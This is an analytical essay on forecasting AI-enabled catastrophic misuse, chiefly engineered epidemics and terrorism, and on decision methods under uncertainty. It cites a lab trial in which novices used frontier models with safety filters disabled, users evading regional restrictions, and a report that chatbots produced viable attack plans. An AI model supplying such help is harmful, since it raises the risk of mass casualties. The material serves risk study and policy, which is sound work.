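Narayanan and Kapoor describe a thought experiment in which two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that nobody could tell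 from a track record whether a forecaster habitually overestimates rare risks.

These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Luck in who gets the more predictable events then outweighs the tiny difference in skill. (With different events, the logarithmic figure should be even higher, about two billion.) If F and G forecast the same events, about 100,000 are enough under either score.

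G's habit is also easy to detect for someone who knows to check the forecasts of exactly 1%. The events given that forecast have an average true probability of 0.5%. Over 1,000 such forecasts, G expects ten of the events to happen, but only about five will. If G's 1% were right, the chance of five or fewer would be about 7%. G says 1% only once in every hundred forecasts, so collecting 1,000 of them takes 100,000 forecasts, but somebody who asked G only about rare events would need only 1,000.

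A thousand rare and fairly independent events would still be hard to collect, since an annual epidemic forecast supplies only one a year. If the true chance is practically zero, it would take about 300 years without an epidemic to count strongly against a forecast of 1% a year, because a 1% yearly chance would produce a run that long about 5% of the time. For the expert median of 0.3%, it would take about 1,000 years. An epidemic would be much more informative. If one happened in 2028, it would raise the odds in favor of the forecaster who said 1% over the one who said 0.005% by a factor of 200.

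Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry also inflates forecasts. Because the logarithmic penalty for giving zero to something that then happens is infinite, they think an uncertain forecaster does best by choosing the higher end of their range. But a forecaster who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it is also the right probability for next year given what the forecaster believes, just as the average was right for the spread of answers in Righetti's simulation.

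Selection is a better reason to expect inflated forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their time with others who agree. Biosecurity specialists may have entered their field for similar reasons.

### From extinction to misuse

Ransomware has a reference class of past events, because insurers have many attacks to count. An AI-enabled epidemic has one for some parts of the event but not for others. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but can't invent new ones from scratch. Kaelber, who works on bioengineering and the way natural viruses jump between species, concludes that the near-term danger resembles natural pandemics and past weapons programmes. If so, natural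 epidemics are a reasonable guide to how many people an AI-assisted virus would kill, but not to how many people will try to release one.

An analyst can also choose the wrong reference class. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes how senior officials around President George W. Bush thought of terrorism mainly as something hostile states sponsored, and so discounted al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. Weeks after the attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people and greatly influenced the president's thinking.

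Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". (This is not the Ezell who defended the DHS method.) They think the main weakness of current analysis is that analysts have not listed the catastrophes that might happen, a step that comes before assigning probabilities. They propose that some people systematically invent and refine scenarios while others, with an underwriter's skills, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, adds that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would at least produce estimates from people who price risk for a living. But insurers also have to rely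 on judgement when they price something that has never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask why anyone should trust that judgement.

Their point about theory mostly applies here too. Counting small attacks and extrapolating to large ones, as one might with asteroids, doesn't work for the worst attacks. The anthrax letters, for example, were not a small version of an epidemic. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so a larger mailing would have killed more people without starting an outbreak.

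The main difference between AI misuse and human extinction is that researchers can test aspects of misuse experimentally. For example, they can put novices in a laboratory and see whether AI helps them grow a virus. Forecasters can predict the result and learn within months how accurate they were. There is now a little evidence on whether skill at predicting such a trial carries over to predicting an epidemic.

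### What experts forecast in 2025

In the survey behind the 0.3% figure, Williams and colleagues questioned 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records. Of the specialists, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents gave a baseline estimate of the risk for 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists about a scenario in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In that scenario, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies made their models hard to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the specialists thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

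Oddly, this scenario got a lower figure than the 1.5% for LLMs that match top virologists on a troubleshooting test. A world where half of non-experts can make influenza has already lost most of its protection, while a model can do well on a written test without helping anybody in a laboratory. The difference between two medians from 46 people may be chance, but it seems that many respondents took each scenario to mean that AI had become dangerous and gave much the same answer to all of them.

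The specialists also misjudged how soon the scenarios would occur. Most expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

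Taken literally, the survey then implied a 2028 risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people later that year, the median was again 0.3%. The second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but superforecasters and specialists had given similar answers in the first survey. Perhaps some respondents had not heard about o3, or had decided that the test mattered less than the first panel thought. Some may have remembered the published 0.3% and stayed close to it, an effect Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. An official who had planned around the first survey would have expected a fivefold rise once LLMs passed the test, which the second panel did not report.

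### Novices in a laboratory

Parry and colleagues designed their survey around a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's usefulness in biology. For the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use it with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

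The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

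Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with LLMs and five without. The table compares those success rates with the predictions of Parry and colleagues' respondents.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
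| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 27% forecast was clearly too high. It implies about 21 successes among the 77 people with LLMs, and there were four. The evidence against the 12% forecast for the other group is weaker. It implies nine successes among 76 people, but even if it were correct, there would be about a one in ten chance of five or fewer.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the ratio precisely. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

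Other measurements suggest that the LLMs helped somewhat. In the cell task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those in the LLM group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people completed the step in the LLM group than in the other group for 21 of them. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

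Which forecasters did best therefore depends on the question. Superforecasters came closest on the success rates and virologists were furthest off, which Parry and colleagues take as a hint that forecasting skill may matter more here than subject knowledge. But the median virologist's two answers imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' doubling. An analyst who wants to know how much AI adds to the danger needs the multiplier at least as much as the rates. The survey included only 17 virologists, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

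The trial, on which Righetti was a senior author, is also a rough check on Righetti's laboratory threshold. Its results make an increase of ten percentage points unlikely, although the participants and tasks were different.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which would make the work easier than in real life, but they gave participants only four hours of training in using LLMs and didn't let them study the subject outside the sessions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

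Novices were already getting much more out of LLMs on work that needs only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts too, on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Specialists who extrapolated from written tests to the laboratory in 2025 would have overestimated the laboratory results, while those who extrapolated from their own experience of slow progress in AI had underestimated the test results. Their errors were not all in the direction that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

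### How the trial changed the outbreak forecasts

The median outbreak forecast fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the trial's result. A small revision is reasonable because the trial studied novices, and a forecaster may think most of the danger comes from trained biologists, governments or accidents.

Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best. Their median outbreak forecast was 0.18% before they learned the trial's result and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat lower than everybody else's. But before the result, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70, compared with 200 for the whole panel. People who had shown skill at a related question disagreed about the epidemic almost as widely as people who hadn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether skill transfers therefore also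 applies to forecasts of misuse, at least for epidemics.

The second round of forecasts covered a notably narrower range. The forecasters may have learned something from the trial, but they had also seen each other's answers, and people who move towards the middle of a group agree more even if they have learned nothing about epidemics.

The survey is more informative about how the forecasters connect laboratory skill to risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. The estimate would be 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded and 0.3% if 5% did, so a tenfold rise in novices' success would raise the estimated risk about fourfold. Righetti's model gives a similar result, with the risk roughly tripling when only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises elevenfold. The agreement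 doesn't show that either is right, but a reader who rejects both baselines can still learn that informed people expect the risk to rise much more slowly than novices' skill.

Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts that could soon be checked by repeating the trial. The median respondent predicted that 7% of the LLM group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the predictions ran only from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 people in the LLM group, only a result of exactly five successes would fall inside that range, so the trial is too small to distinguish between predictions this close together. But a result of 25% would show that nearly everyone had underestimated the models.

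### Twenty years of terrorism forecasts

The best evidence that fine distinctions between probabilities carry information comes from geopolitical forecasting. In a 2018 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a large tournament to coarser categories. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so when forecasters said 65% rather than 75%, the difference usually reflected something they knew. But most of the tournament's questions had answers within months, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The result therefore gives little reason to trust the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% for an epidemic.

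Forecasts of nuclear terrorism are a closer comparison. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed about 80 security specialists, who on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%. A year later Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, published a model of nuclear terrorism whose illustrative inputs also gave a 29% chance over a decade.

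No such attack has happened in the two decades since. If the chance was 29% in each decade, there was about a 50% chance of no attack in either, so the absence of one is weak evidence against the forecast. It only doubles the odds that an attack was practically impossible rather than 29% likely per decade.

John Mueller, who co-wrote the homeland security calculations discussed earlier, held a similar view. He listed 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome to build and use a bomb. If they had a one-in-two chance at each, they would succeed about once in a million attempts, and with a one-in-three chance, about once in 3.5 billion. These figures are for one attempt, while Bunn's estimate covers a decade in which several groups might try, so they are not directly comparable. But no plausible number of attempts would account for the difference.

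Evidence about the premises of this dispute might help settle it, though another twenty years without an attack would not. Mueller's multiplication assumes that each obstacle remains just as hard for a group that has overcome the others, although such a group is probably unusually able. The result also depends on whether a group that fails at one step can try again. Analysts of AI misuse disagree about the same questions, which they can study by running trials.

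### Attempts to misuse AI

AI companies can see some attempts at misuse directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state used the company's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Extortionists broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed.

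Five more cases concern biology. In one, virologists asked for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The users hid their locations to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but they were working scientists and the company does not claim that they meant harm. None of the five is an established case of deliberate misuse under a strict definition.

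Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. Most misuse estimates lack even a count like this, but an analyst would struggle to turn it into a rate of attempted attacks, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme and the scientists may not know which they are working for. Anthropic says that most of the researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

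The published cases cannot substitute for statistics, because Anthropic chose them for being notable rather than typical and can describe only what it detected on its own models. They do show that several steps in the cyber models occur, such as small groups running attacks that used to need many skilled people. They provide almost no evidence about the weakest input in Righetti's estimate, because none of the five biology cases involved a lone person trying to start an epidemic. Those five cases are more relevant to state programmes.

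Evidence about terrorists is thinner and changes quickly. A May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel argued that many feared AI threats were still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews in which former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier. The group had made it part of both combat and daily operations.

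These accounts are consistent if terrorists mostly use AI to get better at what they already do. In that case, its first measurable effect should be on familiar attacks, which are common enough to count. Forecasters could predict, for instance, the number of bombing trials next year in which prosecutors will present chatbot records as evidence of planning. A few years of results would show which forecasters were good at such questions, but not whether they could also judge the risk of an epidemic.

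According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. This should raise an analyst's estimate of how much help a terrorist could get from a chatbot, but it doesn't show how many terrorists will ask, or how many of those lacked a workable plan before.

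### Nine predictions without probabilities

A forecast can be testable without a number. In October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center that Juelich co-wrote, set out nine falsifiable predictions about how the first big attack of this kind may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why.

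Stephen Casper, another co-author, explained the approach in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). The paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds to define a critical incident. With a definition like this, people who disagree about much else can agree afterwards on whether the event happened.

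One prediction Casper described is that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight one, which its developer keeps on its own computers. This prediction is hard to refute. Every model is either open-weight or closed-weight, so only an attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would count against it, and after 50 deaths few people would call that model's safeguards good. The prediction could be properly tested if the authors named in advance the models they consider well safeguarded.

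The word "probably" makes the prediction even harder to refute. If the first attack did involve a well-safeguarded model, the authors could fairly say that they had only called this unlikely. If they had given the prediction a 90% chance, they would lose a definite number of points under a scoring rule for a miss, and a reader could compare them with a rival who had said 60%. But there will be only one first attack, so even with probabilities attached, it would provide only a single test of all nine predictions, which partly overlap.

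Predictions like these can still help a company choose what to fix. If the prediction about open-weight models is right, a developer about to publish one has a reason to remove dangerous knowledge first, since it can't take the model back. The predictions are less useful to the minister considering the $200 million early-detection programme, who needs to know whether the chance of an epidemic is above 0.4% a year. They only describe what an attack will look like if one happens, so years without an attack would not count against them.

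## Ranges and robust choice in place of one number

Suppose the minister considering the $200 million early-detection programme asks a panel of advisers for the yearly chance of an epidemic. They decline to give a single number and agree only that the evidence rules out anything below 0.1% or above 3%. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability, meaning the set of all probability assignments the evidence leaves open. The handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that each event then has a lowest and a highest probability, here 0.1% and 3%. The set is like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion.

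The idea is attractive because some evidence doesn't point to any particular number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Somebody who put the chance that toothpaste comes next at 54% would struggle to explain why it isn't 18% or 91%. A faster computer wouldn't help, because what is missing is evidence. (Elga gives the example in order to argue that a rational person needs a single number even here.)

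The advisers' range has no best guess or average, because they don't consider any part of it more likely than the rest. In Righetti's range of 0.02% to 1.4%, some values are more likely than others, so an analyst can average the simulated results and act on the average. A 95% confidence interval, like the one from the laboratory trial with novices, comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. It narrows as more people take part, whereas asking more advisers might well widen their range.

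### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes another way to separate what experts know from what they don't. Officials would still ask for a probability, but also how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. The belief in rolling a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because one of the six sides is known to have a star. The plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, which gives 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance about the unseen sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the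 share of stars among the sides they have seen.

The same method can handle sources that contradict each other. Suppose an informant tells the police that a group is planning an attack with a chatbot's help. The police think there is a 30% chance that the informant really knows, and that otherwise the tip is worthless. With only this tip, their belief in an attack is 30%, but the other 70% is not evidence against one. Then an undercover officer, who has a 50% chance of really knowing, reports that there is no such plan. If the two sources are independent, there are four cases:

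| Who really knows | Weight | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the informant | 15% | Attack |
| Only the officer | 35% | No attack |
| Neither | 35% | Neither |
| Both | 15% | Impossible, since they contradict each other |

Analysts disagree about what to do with the weight on the impossible case. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, which gives an attack a belief of 15% and a plausibility of 65%. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the remaining weights, which gives a belief of 18% and a plausibility of 59%.

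The results can differ much more when an analyst has to guess what an expert meant. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because both have evidence for a catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If the remainder represents confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is 3% under Yager's rule and 4.2% under Dempster's. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for forecasters who have read the same few laboratory trials. Lohn describes a different method for experts who share evidence, and acknowledges that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

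The two extra questions are probably more useful for finding out why people disagree. In one study of existential catastrophe from AI, a sceptical group put the chance at 0.1% and a worried group at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had a lot of evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group had hardly any evidence either way. This relies on a formula that turns the answers into a probability by dividing the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it. The formula gives the right answer for the die, but it would give a 100% chance of catastrophe for an expert with slight evidence for one and none against it, so it is safer to leave the answers unconverted.

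### When a range is enough

The early-detection programme, which would halve the losses from an epidemic, breaks even at 0.04% a year if the government values each death prevented at $9 million. The advisers' whole range is above that, so the minister can buy the programme without further agreement among them. If the government uses $1 million, the break-even probability is 0.4%, which is inside the range. The programme would then cost $150 million a year more than it saves if the probability is 0.1%, and save $1.3 billion a year more than it costs if the probability is 3%.

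So people who disagree by a factor of 30 can still agree on many purchases. For the others, the minister has to make a further judgement, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so.

One rule is to prepare for the worst, as Brown and Cox's defender did. The minister finds each option's highest expected loss across all the probabilities in the set, then chooses the option for which that loss is lowest. If each death is valued at $1 million, the highest expected yearly loss is $3 billion without the programme and $1.7 billion with it, including the programme's cost, so the minister buys it.

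In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences, as Savage had done for expected value. They relaxed the classical axiom of independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Their version requires this only when the third option has a guaranteed result. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion. Under this axiom, someone who is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if an epidemic comes and one that pays $100 if it doesn't should be at least as happy to let a coin decide which ticket they get, because their chance of winning is then 50% whether or not the epidemic comes.

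Anyone whose preferences obey these two axioms and three more routine ones chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and judged every option by its lowest expected value. This can describe the people who preferred the known proportions in Ellsberg's urn. But the set is inferred from the person's choices, as Savage's probabilities were. A very cautious official and a very ignorant one could have the same set, so the theorem doesn't show that the set matches the evidence.

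Another rule is to minimise regret, the gap between the result of an option and the best result available had one known the true probability. A minister who buys the programme will regret it by $150 million if the chance is 0.1%. One who doesn't will regret it by $1.3 billion if the chance is 3%. Buying has the smaller maximum regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with the worst-case rule, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. They part company over a safeguard with a break-even probability of 2%, such as a $1 billion programme that does the same job:

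| Break-even probability | Does the range settle it? | Worst-case rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Yes | Buy | Buy |
| 0.4% | No | Buy | Buy |
| 2% | No | Buy | Don't buy |
| 4% | Yes | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Both rules still have the minister act on a single probability. Under the worst-case rule, the minister judges every safeguard as if the chance of an epidemic were 3%, the top of the range. Under the regret rule, with only two options, the minister acts as if it were 1.55%, the midpoint. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same midpoint result for a planner choosing between a familiar policy and an uncertain one. So an official who adopts the regret rule because no single probability is justified still acts on one, and nobody has argued for it.

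Another oddity of the regret rule is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the minister has rejected the $1 billion programme, and a contractor then offers one that costs $1.6 billion and removes 90% of the losses. If the chance is 3%, the new programme would be by far the best choice, so the maximum regret from doing nothing rises from $500 million to $1.1 billion. The new programme has a maximum regret of $1.51 billion, while the $1 billion programme's is still $950 million. That is now the lowest of the three, so under the regret rule the minister should buy the $1 billion programme after all.

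### Robust decision making, step by step

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for cases in which the parties can't agree on a forecast. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best policy. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the reverse, in which analysts start with a policy and look for the conditions under which it would fail. A simplified version of the early-detection decision can illustrate the four steps of the process.

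1. The people responsible agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Here the goal is to save more than the programme costs. The yearly chance of an epidemic could be 0.1%, 0.5% or 3%, the loss could be $100 billion, $300 billion or $900 billion, and the programme could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of it.
2. Analysts calculate how the policy would do in every combination. There are 27 here, while a real study uses a computer model to try hundreds or thousands.
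3. They search the failures for what they have in common, a step known as scenario discovery. The programme costs more than it saves in ten of the 27 futures. Seven of those have a 0.1% chance of an epidemic and none has a 3% chance. Even at 0.1%, the programme pays for itself if the loss is $900 billion and it removes at least 30% of it.
4. They weigh the options against each other, and return to the first step if somebody can think of a better one. The minister might start with a small pilot programme and expand it if a repeat of the laboratory trial finds that 25% of novices succeed.

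Plans that change in response to new information, like this pilot, are often the most valuable product of the exercise. When RAND tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan in 200 futures, the plan exceeded its cost limit in about 120 of them. A version with the same initial investments, but with a check every five years and corrections if a shortage was developing, exceeded the limit in about 30.

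RAND has also applied the method to deliberate attacks. After September 2001, US insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress promised to compensate them for losses from very large attacks if they resumed coverage. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know if it saved taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain inputs thousands of times and found that the answer depended mostly on two of them, the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to pay for afterwards.

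The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed this share would be zero and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about the share, it would save them money. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

The analysts still used probabilities. They took an insurance modelling company's estimate of the chance of a large attack, varied it up and down, and plotted it as one axis of a chart instead of treating it as a fixed input. The method worked well here partly because the other decisive uncertainty was how generous Congress would be, which its members could judge better than anyone. In the early-detection example, much depends on the chance of an epidemic, which the advisers declined to estimate, so the minister has to judge it, though the minister does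 learn when that judgment matters.

### Arbitrary ends and hidden weights

Critics of ranges ask why the advisers' range should start at 0.1% and not at 0.05%. They argue that evidence too thin to justify one precise number can hardly justify two. The usual reply is that the ends don't have to be exact. A safeguard that breaks even at 0.04%, for example, is worthwhile whether the range starts at 0.1% or 0.05%. Some philosophers also allow the ends to be blurred, and Lyon (2017) merges two models of belief into one in which degrees of belief are vague.

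That reply works only if there is little doubt about the ends of the range. A quarter of the forecasters in the follow-up survey put the chance of an epidemic at 0.005% or less. If the minister takes them seriously, the range no longer settles whether to make even the purchase with a break-even probability of 0.04%. Under the worst-case rule, the decision depends on the top of the range. At 3%, halving a $100 billion loss is worth up to $1.5 billion a year, but if one adviser persuades the others to extend the range to 10%, it is worth up to $5 billion.

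Worst-case rules can also block every change. In *Using Ordinal Voting*, the planner knows how well the existing policy works but has only upper and lower bounds for the new one. The lower bound is always below the known value of the existing policy, so a planner following the worst-case rule keeps that policy regardless of the evidence. A regulator in the same position would never approve a new AI model. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes worst-case choices as "often too conservative".

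Gilboa and Schmeidler's version is less extreme than this suggests, because it uses the worst average result across a set of probabilities, not the worst possible outcome. Suppose an AI model would bring $5 billion a year in benefits and add at most three percentage points to the chance of a $100 billion epidemic. Its worst expected loss is $3 billion, so the regulator would approve it. People would then argue about which probabilities belong in the set, and those who want to block the model would have a reason to push for higher ones.

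Robust decision making still has this problem, because somebody has to choose the futures. The early-detection programme pays for itself in 17 of the 27 futures. If a sceptic on the panel asks the analysts to include a 0.01% chance of an epidemic, that adds nine futures, and the programme pays for itself in none of them. Its share then falls from more than half to 17 of 36, which is less than half. Counting futures treats them as equally likely, so whoever chooses them is implicitly assigning probabilities.

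Defenders can answer that the description of where the programme fails matters, not the count. The sceptic's additions don't change that description, since the programme still fails mostly where epidemics are very unlikely. This is a good answer for analysts who stop at the description, but an official still has to decide whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. A rough judgement may be sufficient, as it was for members of Congress who found it hard to believe that they would pay nothing after a huge attack.

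### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that a person with an imprecise probability can turn down a guaranteed gain. Someone might tell this person about two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow", then offer the bets one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

Anyone with a single probability of rain will take at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But if a person's range is 10% to 80%, each bet is favourable in part of the range and unfavourable in the rest, so refusing either one seems reasonable. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately will refuse both.

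A government could make the same mistake if it acted only when the entire range favoured acting. It would turn down the early-detection programme because the chance of an epidemic might be 0.1%. It would also block an AI model that would bring $400 million a year in benefits but raise the chance of an epidemic by half, because the original chance might be 3%. Buying the programme and allowing the model would be better than doing neither, whatever the chance, because the model's benefits exceed the programme's cost by $200 million and the programme prevents more harm than the model adds.

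Elga considers and rejects several ways to rule out such behaviour while keeping the range. The person could bet according to the midpoint, 45%, but that is as arbitrary as having a precise probability. Elga later noted that it can also lead to bets that no single probability would justify. The person could narrow the range to 60–80% after refusing bet A, but refusing a bet is no more evidence about the event than putting on a raincoat is evidence of rain. Or the person could refuse bet A while planning to accept B. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan, since B has the same consequences whether or not they refused A.

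Some philosophers accept that refusing both bets can be rational, among them Isaac Levi, who had defended imprecise probabilities decades earlier. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, thinks Elga's argument falls short, and Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that one can avoid it by treating an imprecise probability as vague, like the word "tall". Every precise number in the range favours at least one of the bets, so on this view a person could hold that refusing both is a mistake even though it is vague which one they should take.

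Planning ahead answers Elga's objection better for a government than Elga allows. A finance ministry that sees both proposals can compare all four combinations of accepting and rejecting them before deciding on either, and it will notice that rejecting both is worse than accepting both. Unlike Elga's bettor, the ministry also has reasons to keep to its plan, because companies and other ministries rely on it. The objection is a good one against departments that decide separately and each choose the end of the range that suits them.

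Even if Elga is right, the argument doesn't support any particular estimate of misuse. Elga says that two rational people might have different precise probabilities on the same evidence. Each of the minister's advisers would need to have one number, but they wouldn't have to agree on it.

### Uses in AI policy

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly recommended these methods for AI policy without carrying them out in full. Lohn had not yet seen anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes software that would test policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

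Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on robust decision making to argue that organisations which disagree about the probability of a disaster can still tell each other what they would do if one began. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which AI developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act. An official reading the plans could find out before an emergency that two agencies each expected the other to shut down a dangerous service. But a company may not want to reveal its plans, and somebody would still have to choose the scenarios.

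*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies imprecise probability to regulating companies that know more about their AI systems than the regulator does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the worst-case and regret rules for decisions about AI that far surpasses people.

RAND's recent work on AI also aims for robustness, though it does not follow the full procedure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise measures that would avert a strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes. (This is Karl Mueller, not the John Mueller who criticised homeland security spending.) *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic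 caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The exercises revealed gaps in what the government could do in that situation. Testing whether a policy for closing those gaps would also work in other situations would require the many model runs used in robust decision making.

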